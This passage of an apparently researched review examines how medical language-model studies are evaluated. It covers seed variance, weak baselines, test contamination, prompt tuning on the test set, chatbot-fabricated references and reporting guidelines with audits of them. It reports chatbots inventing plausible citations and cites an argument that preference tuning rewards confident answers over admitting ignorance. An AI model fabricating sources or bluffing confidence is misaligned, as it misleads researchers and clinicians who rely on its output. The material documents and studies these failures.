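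Other recent comparisons are also mixed. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models appraise medical articles and found a significant difference between the general and specialist models in only one pair. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the medically tuned UltraMedical understood medical jargon worse than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) ranked Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro first and its medical model MedGemma 27B third among ten models. The ranking could help a clinic choose a model, but it can't isolate the effect of medical training because the models also differ in size and age.

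Medical training may also help models more with exams than with medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them, and the two MedGemma models fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. But on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam practice, the smaller MedGemma fell only about as much as the average model.

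### Gains that shrink under equal settings

A number called the seed fixes a chatbot's random choices of words. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models 20 times each with different seeds. AIME 2024, a competition exam, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers report that scores on it had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Changing the temperature, a setting for how random the choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. A team that runs each model once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of training.

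They then re-tested models from many teams on the same software and hardware, with suitable settings for each model and ten seeds per exam. The table gives some of the gains, in percentage points, over each team's starting model.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
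| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| s1.1 | SFT | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the repeat found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up. LIMR and Oat-Zero did well on the 2024 exam but gained nothing on the 2025 one, which suggests that they were overfitted to the older test.

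Some reinforcement learning gains on other tests were large, but their size depended on the baseline. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Oat-Zero scored 79.4%, compared with 64.3% for its base model. A version that the base model's own developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 82.9%, so a reader who saw only the first comparison would have overestimated the benefit of the new training.

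SFT did better in these tests, but the SFT models learned from solutions written by larger models, so they had better training material as well as a different method. The tests therefore don't show that SFT does better with equal data. They also covered mathematics, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead of preferred ones, so the size of the gains may not carry over to DPO in medicine. A medical test with 30 cases would still be just as unstable.

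Other researchers have found the same fault with baselines. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning improved reasoning. They found no improvement, because the papers had understated the original models' scores. In work on physics equations, 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning was faster than conventional methods had understated those methods' performance.

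### Test questions in the training data

Even an otherwise fair comparison is unreliable if the model was trained on the test questions. This contamination can happen when developers train a base model on web pages that include published exam questions, or when a team's own tuning data overlap with its test. Jeong and colleagues left one model out of two comparisons because its developers had trained it on questions from the same collection as the test. They also removed training examples that also appeared in the test portion of a widely used set of radiology questions.

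Test questions in the tuning data inflate the measured gain, because only the tuned model has seen them. Wu and colleagues found that contamination of the base model can also create a false gain, even though both models have seen the questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which can't teach mathematics, and its score on MATH-500 still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, while correct rewards did. They attribute the MATH-500 gain to training that helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

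Researchers can check for contamination by searching the training data for the test questions, but most developers keep that data secret. Wu and colleagues instead gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a newer set of problems, so skill at guessing how problems end can't explain its MATH-500 result.

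Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices of a medical question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The two best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Across the twelve models, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher on questions that a model could reconstruct. If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, a 7.4-point advantage on them adds only about 2 points to its total score, far too little to explain accuracies above 80%.

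This estimate may understate the effect of familiarity, because a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen. The estimate may also overstate the effect, because a model may work out a question it hasn't seen from distinctive answer choices, and questions that are easy to reconstruct may be easier to answer anyway.

A third approach is to use questions written after the model's training ended. New questions may also be harder, so the team should compare the gains from tuning instead of raw scores. DeepScaleR's starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025, so a fall of that size in a tuned model would not by itself prove contamination.

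According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, researchers at NYU Langone compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialist tools that doctors already use. The general models did better on 500 questions from public tests, but peer reviewers objected that the models' developers might have trained them on the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them, and the general models did better again.

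OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and the researchers stood by the study. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the new test, because the researchers had published only sample questions. Both complaints have some force, but publishing the full set so that others could check it would also expose it to the next round of training. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped to collect the data and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. An independent group that keeps the questions private and runs every system on them would address most of these objections.

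### When researchers tune the prompt on the test

Researchers can also contaminate a test by using it to choose their prompts. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with every one of them. If each prompt leads to mistakes on different questions, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck alone. In practice the mistakes overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but it always favours the model whose prompts the team worked on most. Teams can avoid this by choosing the prompt on separate questions and then running the test once.

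In one well-studied area, hardly any authors report locking the test set before they refine the prompt. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies of models that help with reviews of the medical literature, for instance by screening articles. The studies' authors did not report locking the test set first in 439 of their 440 evaluations (99.8%). The studies also scored low for describing the model (0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the study protocol (0.12).

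Some of these teams may have locked the test set without reporting it. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as showing a low risk of bias, so they didn't consider the studies generally unsound. But authors claimed superiority over a comparator in 64.8% of the evaluations, and readers have almost no way to tell how much of the reported advantage came from tuning on the test set.

### What a small team can't leave out

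A hospital team with one programmer and a few hours of physician time can reasonably object that nobody could run all these baselines. The full prompt search by Jeong and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes for each of 110 combinations, or 9 to 28 hours for one model on one test, using two to four powerful graphics processors. Each extra baseline in the example would also give the physicians another 1,000 replies to rate.

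The objection is much weaker for tests that a computer can score. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions for $60.60. The prompt search can also be small, as long as it is equal. Trying ten prompts on each model is fairer than trying 110 on one and using a default for the other. *Big Claims, Small Margins* recommends running cheap baselines on the same data with the same tuning budget, and marking any score copied from another paper. Where physicians have to rate the answers, they can rate 200 replies from each of five systems instead of 1,000 from one. The confidence intervals will be wider, but a less precise comparison is more useful than a precise score for one system alone.

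The baselines a paper needs depend on its claim. A paper about DPO as a method needs to compare it with the original model, given an equally good prompt, and with SFT on the same data. A paper that recommends using the model in a hospital can omit the SFT comparison, because knowing which training step helped doesn't benefit patients. It needs to compare the model with the hospital's current process, to show whether patients would be better or worse off, and with the best ready-made model the hospital could use instead. The test cases must not have been used in training or in choosing the prompt.

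The top-ranked ready-made model isn't always the best choice, because privacy and cost also matter. Privacy rules may require a model that runs on the hospital's own computers, which excludes most of the leading ones. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma model and the most expensive model in its comparison. A small tuned model that scores a few points lower could still be the better choice for a rural clinic, provided it does at least as well as the clinic's current arrangement.

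## References to papers that do not exist

Anyone can look up the papers a study cites, though outsiders can rarely check whether the team gave its baseline a fair chance. Sometimes a cited paper doesn't exist. Critics found one such reference in Baldeo's retracted study of generative AI. These references are still uncommon in medicine but are increasing quickly, and journals and conferences disagree about what to do with papers that contain them.

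### How a fabricated reference gets into a paper

A language model that answers from memory writes a reference as it writes anything else, by choosing likely next words. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), an analysis by *Nature*'s news team, gives an example of a fabricated reference from an experiment with GPT-4o. The model cited a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments and named three researchers who have published together as its authors. The journal is real, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, a code that identifies a publication, begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads nowhere. Nearly 20% of the 176 references in the experiment were fabricated.

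Preference tuning may make models more likely to cite papers that do not exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident, well-formed answers and penalizes "I don't know", which encourages a model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each model fabricated between 14% and 95% of its references. References to famous papers tended to be real. The models fabricated 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. Most research on preference-tuned chatbots has appeared since 2022, so researchers in this field cite recent papers, the kind these models were most likely to invent.

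Authors can also cite a fake reference without asking for new references. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. Others may have trusted a database. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on attacks against language models, which more than one published paper cites. A fabricated reference therefore does not prove that the author who cited it used a chatbot.

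Tools that search for papers before citing them are much less likely to make up references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from academic search tools and concluded that these tools almost never invent a paper.

### Why reviewers miss it

Few reviewers look up references. In a survey of 30 reviewers by Xu and colleagues, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake. About two-thirds of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found had only one or two suspicious references, in a field where the median paper cites 39 works. A reviewer would need to know the literature on the paper's specific topic well to notice them.

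*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to their journal versions and estimated that 85% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample left out every preprint that journals had rejected, so journals may catch more than 15% of fakes. Grounded AI, the company that worked with *Nature*, flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work. That suggests publishers stop a large share, though the company sells the screening tool and so has an interest in the result.

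### How an automatic audit works

The largest audit of medical papers is Topaz, Roguin and Gupta's *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* from May 2026. The researchers extracted 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Of these, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier (PMID), the number given to each article in the medical index PubMed. A program looked up each number and compared the title on record with the title in the reference.

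Many mismatches are slips in citing real papers. One paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a loose shortening of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities. The researchers filtered out errors in the extracted text, then had a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, remove formatting slips like this one. The program searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated only if none listed it.

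Three reviewers then independently checked a blinded sample of 500 entries and found that the program's precision was 91%. Their agreement was 0.71 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The letter describes this as agreement in about seven of every ten cases, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the raw agreement must have been higher. The check did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the program missed.

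The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. (Retraction Watch's report on the letter gives 4,406, with two digits swapped.) Its precision was 91%, so about 3,700 of them are actually fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one flagged reference. The figure rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Odd formatting should cause about the same number of false alarms each year, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase.

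Audits would be badly wrong without a thorough manual check. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers by matching titles against databases, but only 295 contained a fabricated reference. Xu and colleagues found that over half of their 2,530 flagged references were genuine, and it took 16 people about a month to establish this. They also asked their 13 models to sort 100 references into real and invalid ones. Even with web search, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

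### What the *Lancet* audit left out

Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PMID. These were mostly websites, books and reports, but the exclusion also left any fake without a PMID unchecked. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own, so the program could catch a fake only if it carried another paper's number. A chatbot might have made the number up, or a publisher's software might have matched the fake to the wrong record, as a reader commented below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The same reader found nine fakes without a PMID in a single materials science article, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

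This gap is probably wider for papers on preference-tuned models. The original InstructGPT and DPO papers appeared at NeurIPS, and many later ones exist only as preprints. PubMed lists few papers of either kind. If a clinical paper cites 20 medical articles and 20 machine-learning papers, the audit would check roughly half of its references and probably miss an invented study of DPO. The rate of one in 277 may therefore be much too low for this literature.

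### Why the estimates differ

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references, with or without a PMID, from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They estimated the share of references that were fabricated without trying to decide which ones were. Some references have always been impossible to trace because of a garbled title or an obscure source, so the researchers took the untraceable share before ChatGPT as normal and attributed any later excess to language models. If 1.0% of references were untraceable in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, for instance, they would count 0.3% as fabricated.

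By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 0.39% on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts preprints in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trend continued to December, the researchers estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

The two audits give very different rates even for the same archive. The PubMed Central papers in the sample have 51 references each on average, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 50 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025, a rate 27 times lower. They excluded references without a PMID, which probably explains much of the gap. The higher estimate could also include references that were harder to trace after 2022 for reasons other than fabrication. But it would miss widely copied fakes, because the researchers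 accepted a title as real if several papers cited it.

Naddaf and Quill counted publications that cite nonexistent work, rather than the individual references. Grounded AI's tool ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025, all from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one nonexistent work and 22 cited only genuine works, and they could not settle the other 13. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's 7 million or so publications cite nonexistent work. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 85,000 to 140,000. The true number is probably higher, since the tool also flagged some risk in a few hundred publications that nobody checked.

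### Rates at AI conferences

Chatbots invent references, and papers by AI researchers contain more invented references than medical papers do. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and found that the share with a fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated references in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found untraceable references in up to 6% of papers at some computing conferences.

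| Audit | Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS | 1.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 2.6% |

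The 1.6% from Xu and colleagues includes real papers cited under a seriously wrong title. The rate they found already averaged 0.9% between 2020 and 2024, so chatbots can't have caused all of it.

None of these audits gives a separate rate for medical or legal studies of language models. The nearest evidence is Sakai and colleagues' comparison of research areas at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference. "Safety and Alignment in LLMs", the area closest to preference tuning, was among those with a high share of papers containing fabricated references. But the word "Preference" was more typical of the titles of papers without them. A rate of 1% to 3% for applied studies from 2025 is a guess that fits the table.

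### What journals, conferences and arXiv do about it

Conferences have become strict about fake references. ICLR (2026), another leading AI conference, used a program to check the references in its 19,525 submissions. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. The organizers rejected all papers with confirmed fakes and allowed appeals. The organizers of ACL 2026 went further and threw out over 100 papers they had already accepted, whose authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

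In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as a hallucinated reference. CERN Courier reports that after the ban, some of them will have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that anyone could enforce the rule at scale. Gault (2026) reports that the number of submissions had doubled in two years, and the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that arXiv has accepted at most two papers per author per month since 1 October.

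Journals vary more in how they respond. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references, and she bars their authors from resubmitting. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers already in print.

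### From a false citation to false results

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, justified the ban by saying that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. All three treat a false citation as evidence about the rest of the work.

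If a cited paper does not exist, the authors can't have read it, and nobody who approved the manuscript looked it up. Readers can reasonably wonder whether the same people checked the tables.

None of these audits compares how often fabricated references appear in papers with sound and unsound results, so they can't establish how much a fabricated reference should lower trust in a paper's results. Suppose 10% of papers have seriously wrong results, and 6% of those contain a fabricated reference, compared with 2% of sound papers. Out of 1,000 papers, 6 unsound ones and 18 sound ones would then contain a fabricated reference. Finding one would raise the chance that a paper's results are seriously wrong from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify checking the paper more closely but not to conclude that its results are wrong. If fabricated references were equally common in both groups, finding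 one would leave the chance at 10%.

Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so fabricated references seem to go along with other signs of poor work. But the moderators don't audit data either, so this is only weak evidence about whether the results were wrong.

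A study's ratings and its reference list usually come from separate work, so physicians may have scored 200 answers carefully even if one author later asked a chatbot to tidy the bibliography. In January 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dental journal paper on using ChatGPT to estimate dental practices' carbon emissions cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be more proportionate than retraction when such references are incidental to the findings.

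The inference is much stronger where references serve as data. A review that pools the results of 30 studies has a false result if some of the studies don't exist. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that such cases amount to data fabrication. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper appeared to have 18 fabricated references out of 30, and review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. A study that copies its human baseline from a nonexistent paper likewise has no real baseline.

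### Real papers that don't support the claim

Citing a real paper for something it doesn't show is much more common. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* combined earlier checks of medical papers and estimated that 14.5% of cited claims were inaccurate (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%). Earlier reviews had reported higher figures, mainly because they divided errors by the number of references instead of the number of claims checked. Even this lower estimate is about 50 times the rate of fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central.

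Better AI tools may fabricate fewer references but still cite the wrong papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three AI agents on open questions in biomedicine, and nearly all the works they cited existed. An LLM judge then compared 4,649 of the citations with the claims they were meant to support. It rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

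These errors are also harder to find. Anyone can discover in a minute that a title doesn't exist, but a reader who looks up a real title is reassured to find it. Suppose a paper recommends a tuned chatbot for triage and cites a trial as proof that such chatbots reduce missed emergencies. If the trial measured only nurses' satisfaction, the recommendation would have no support, but every program described above would still pass the reference. Someone would have to read the trial to catch the error.

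## Reporting guidelines and how far papers follow them

Reading a study closely helps only if its authors wrote down what they did. Reporting guidelines are meant to ensure this, and authors usually complete them as checklists, noting the page where each item appears. Since 2024, several groups have published guidelines for studies of language models. Audits have found that most papers omit much of what these guidelines cover, but it is too early to say whether the guidelines are improving reporting.

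### The TRIPOD-LLM items that concern preference tuning

TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in January 2025, extends a 2015 guideline for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. They put 64 candidate items through a shortened Delphi process, in which experts independently rate each item and the organizers revise the list. The final version has 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems by the paper's count, though its table has 49. In the table, 28 subitems apply to every study, whereas the text gives 32. Whether the others apply depends on the study's design and the model's task. For example, only studies that evaluate a model as part of a clinical workflow have to state whether they were registered.

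In the earlier example, a hospital team uses DPO to tune a model on pairs of replies to patients. Under item 5c, the team gives the dates of the oldest and newest text used in training, fine-tuning, reward modelling and testing. DPO has no reward model, but its preference pairs are fine-tuning data, so the item still applies. If the preferences date from 2022 and the advice on a drug changed in 2024, readers can see that the raters may have preferred outdated replies. The dates also help readers check for contamination.

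Item 6b covers the "alignment strategy", such as reinforcement learning or DPO, and its goals, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The goal matters because raters looking for helpfulness may choose different replies from raters looking for safety. But the item is worded so loosely that a paper could arguably satisfy it by writing "We used DPO to make replies more helpful". A team trying to repeat the work would also need to know the starting model, the number of preference pairs and the value of β.

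Items 8a to 8c cover labelling, so they apply to preference data. A team following them reports the instructions it gave labellers, with examples, the number of labellers, the share of the data that more than one of them labelled, and how well they agreed. It also describes the labellers' background or, if a model did the labelling, that model. Describing the model would alert readers to preference leakage if the same model also graded the result.

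Item 11 covers preference tuning and similar training. Authors describe the instructions, data and interface "used for evaluation" and the people "doing evaluation". Evaluation here presumably means giving the feedback that the model learned from, but a hurried author could take it to mean the final test. Item 7d covers the final test, specifically the qualifications and demographics of the people who scored the outputs, the instructions they received and how far they agreed with each other. Item 7e covers how the team compared its model with other models, people or a benchmark.

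Items 6b and 11 apply only to studies that develop a model or a method. Most studies in this literature test a ready-made chatbot, so neither item applies. According to a note under the table, these studies should instead cite whatever the chatbot's developer has published, or state that the information isn't available. *MoMA* (2025), a paper on a system that combines several models for clinical prediction, answers item 11 of its checklist with "N/A. Instruction tuning/alignment strategies are not used." That is a fair answer about the team's own work, but it doesn't cover preference tuning that the developers of the component models may have done.

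TRIPOD-LLM is also a "living" guideline, with an expert panel that meets every three months to consider changes. Gallifant and colleagues ask authors to cite the version they used. Item 11 in the *MoMA* checklist already lacks the word "data", which appears in the published version.

### How the other guidelines differ

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower, covering only how researchers chose, set up and questioned a model when they measured its accuracy. The first version, from September 2024, had six items and mainly covered chatbots used through a website. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to eight categories, which also cover models accessed through a programming interface (API) or run on researchers' own computers.

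Park and colleagues explain why such details matter. A website that offers "gpt-4o" may run any of three versions of that model, released in May, August and November 2024, without telling the user which. A chatbot's answer to one question can also depend on earlier questions in the same conversation, whereas an API normally treats each question separately. In one radiology study they cite, changing "Calculate the LI-RADS category" to "Determine the LI-RADS category" led to substantially different answers about liver scans. The checklist therefore requires at least representative prompts that readers can copy and run.

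The update also requires authors to state whether they changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some authors write "fine-tuning" when they only edited a prompt, so readers could mistake a prompting study for a study of DPO. MI-CLEAR-LLM has no items on the people who supplied preferences or rated the answers.

CHART, from August 2025, covers studies in which chatbots summarize medical evidence or give health advice. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a copy filled in by one research team, contains the checklist's full wording. Researchers who follow CHART report the day and city of each query, all of the chatbot's responses, how they chose the sample size, and whether any responses were harmful, biased or misleading. They also report how many people judged the responses and whether those people knew which chatbot had written them. TRIPOD-LLM has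 no item on blinding, and CHART has none on agreement between raters, so a team with human raters would benefit from using both.

The newest of the four, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items and also covers models that work with images. Some items concern what happens after the test, such as how a clinic would watch for misuse and failures. Authors can answer "partial" as well as yes, no or not applicable. The 54 experts who voted on the checklist accepted all 39 draft items in the first round and all 13 new or revised items in the second. About two-thirds of the developers worked on AI in radiology, and nobody outside the group tried the checklist before its release.

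| Guideline | Studies it covers | Distinctive items |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (January 2025) | Development or testing of language models in healthcare | Goals of preference tuning, who gave the feedback, agreement between raters |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (updated late 2025) | Tests of a model's accuracy | Exact version, prompts ready to copy, whether the weights changed |
| CHART (August 2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | Blinding, sample size, all responses, harmful responses |
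| REFINE (February 2026) | Language models and other large medical models, including those for images | Risk of contamination, monitoring for misuse and failures |

### What the audits found

In *Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies*, Suh, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined how 159 medical studies dealt with randomness. The studies dated from November 2022 to June 2024 and came from journals in the top tenth of their field by impact factor. Because a chatbot's answers vary, readers need to know how many times the researchers asked each question and which answer they used. Only 24 studies (15.1%) reported this clearly, and 134 (84.3%) didn't give the number of attempts. Twenty checked whether repeated answers agreed.

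Which answer counts can change the score considerably. A model that has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and is asked each question three times, will score about 60% if only the first answer counts, 65% by majority vote, and 94% if at least one correct answer is enough. Suh and colleagues found all three methods in use. A team that doesn't disclose its attempts could also run the test several times and publish the best result.

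Some of the same researchers later applied the full original MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist to these 159 studies. The typical study met 6 of the checklist's 14 components, and the best met 11. Only 13.2% stated whether any test data had been used to train the model or choose the prompt.

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies in preparation for CHART. Of these, 65.0% used subjective means to judge the chatbot's success. Only one study described how its prompts were developed, and none adequately described the model's settings.

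The radiology audit, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, is the largest of these, with 246 studies. Three reviewers extracted the data separately after agreeing on 97% of items in a trial with 29 articles. Only 47 studies (19.1%) compared the model with human readers, and 20 of those mentioned blinding. Of all the studies, 26.0% did not report any of their prompts.

| What the paper reported | 159 studies in leading journals | 137 studies of health advice | 246 radiology studies |
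|---|---|---|---|
| Latest publication date | June 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Model version | 96.9% | under 1% | 27.6% |
| Date of use | 50.9% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Full prompts | 49.1% | not given | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts | 15.7% | not given | 22.8% |

The audits' figures for model version differ too much to be measuring the same thing. The first audit probably accepted a name such as "GPT-4", while the other two required an exact release such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. By the stricter standard, most studies don't identify the model they tested, so a second team can't repeat them even if the company still offers that version. The figures for dates and prompts are closer. In all three audits, at least half of the studies left out something essential.

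The radiology audit also found that at least five in six studies didn't report sampling settings such as temperature. It gives two figures for the share that did, 16.7% (41 studies) in the abstract and a table, and 13.8% (34 studies) in the text. Perhaps 34 studies reported the temperature and 41 reported at least one such setting, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers who audit these papers have often also written the guidelines. For example, Chong Hyun Suh led the audit of randomness, was the corresponding author of the radiology audit and helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM. This overlap gives auditors a reason to emphasize poor reporting. But anyone can easily confirm that a date or prompt is missing, and Mei and colleagues found similar gaps in language-technology papers.

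Audits of more recent studies have found much the same. *Reporting Completeness of Clinical Trials Evaluating Large Language Model Interventions in Medicine* (Chen, Blayne and colleagues, 2026) scored 68 reports of clinical trials, most from 2024 and 2025. On average, the reports covered 40% of the items in TRIPOD-LLM, 46% in CONSORT (the main guideline for randomized trials) and 52% in CHART. Lai and colleagues scored 229 studies of models for literature reviews, dating up to December 2025, on an adapted version of CHART and also found an average of 0.52 out of 1.

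These averages give a funding statement as much weight as the model's version. Trial reports usually included the background, aims and disclosures. They reported versions, settings and data much less consistently, and often described harms incompletely. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, also found that background and aims were usually adequate but details of data and prompts were often missing. A trial report could therefore score 50% and still omit most of what a hospital needs to know about safety.

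### Whether guidelines change what authors report

The radiology audit compared 124 studies published before 25 July 2024 with 122 published on or after that date. The share reporting an exact model version hardly changed (26.6% and 28.7%), but the share reporting the number of attempts fell from 27.4% to 18.0%, and the share reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This comparison alone doesn't show that TRIPOD-LLM had no effect or made reporting worse.

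The preprint of TRIPOD-LLM appeared on 25 July 2024, and MI-CLEAR-LLM came out that September. The radiology audit's sample ended in December, before the final TRIPOD-LLM was published. The audit took six months from submission to acceptance. If other papers took as long, one submitted on the day of the preprint would have been accepted in January 2025, too late for the sample. Most papers in the "after" group were therefore probably written without either guideline, as the auditors partly acknowledge when they discuss this delay. The audit is best read as a record of reporting before the guidelines could have had much effect.

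The sample was also too small to detect moderate changes. For the share of studies reporting an exact version, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Because the auditors made 27 comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.002. That share would have had to rise from 27% to about half for the audit to have an 80% chance of finding a significant change.

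The fall in the share of studies that gave their full prompts did pass the threshold, so it is unlikely to be chance. Much of it was a shift from full prompts to partial ones, since the share that gave at least part of their prompts fell less, from 77% to 70%. This may be because later studies used more prompts or longer ones, but the audit didn't examine the cause.

The audit's one apparent improvement is doubtful. The text reports a significant rise in ethics approval, from "42.9% [39 of 124]" to "61.6% [53 of 122]", but 39 of 124 is 31.5% and 53 of 122 is 43.4%. The printed percentages are correct only if the totals are the 91 and 86 studies that mentioned either approval or a waiver. The p-value of 0.01 also doesn't meet the auditors' own threshold for significance. The rise doesn't show better reporting either, since the share of studies that mentioned approval or a waiver fell slightly,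 from 73.4% to 70.5%. More of the later studies used hospital data, which may explain why more of them needed approval.

CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, has existed since March 2020, which allows a longer comparison. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier audits and analysed 421 studies item by item. Studies reported a larger share of the applicable items after the checklist came out than before (p = 0.004). The median share across all years was 68%, so a typical study left out about a third of the items.

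This is better evidence for guidelines, but it isn't strong. The number of items that studies reported did not rise significantly (p = 0.153). Compliance can rise even if studies report no more items, because auditors may mark more items as not applicable. A study that reports 26 items has a compliance of 62% if all 42 apply and 68% if only 38 do. Compliance also showed no upward trend after 2020, which would be surprising if authors had gradually adopted the checklist. Of the 28 earlier audits that used more than one reader, only three measured how well the readers agreed.

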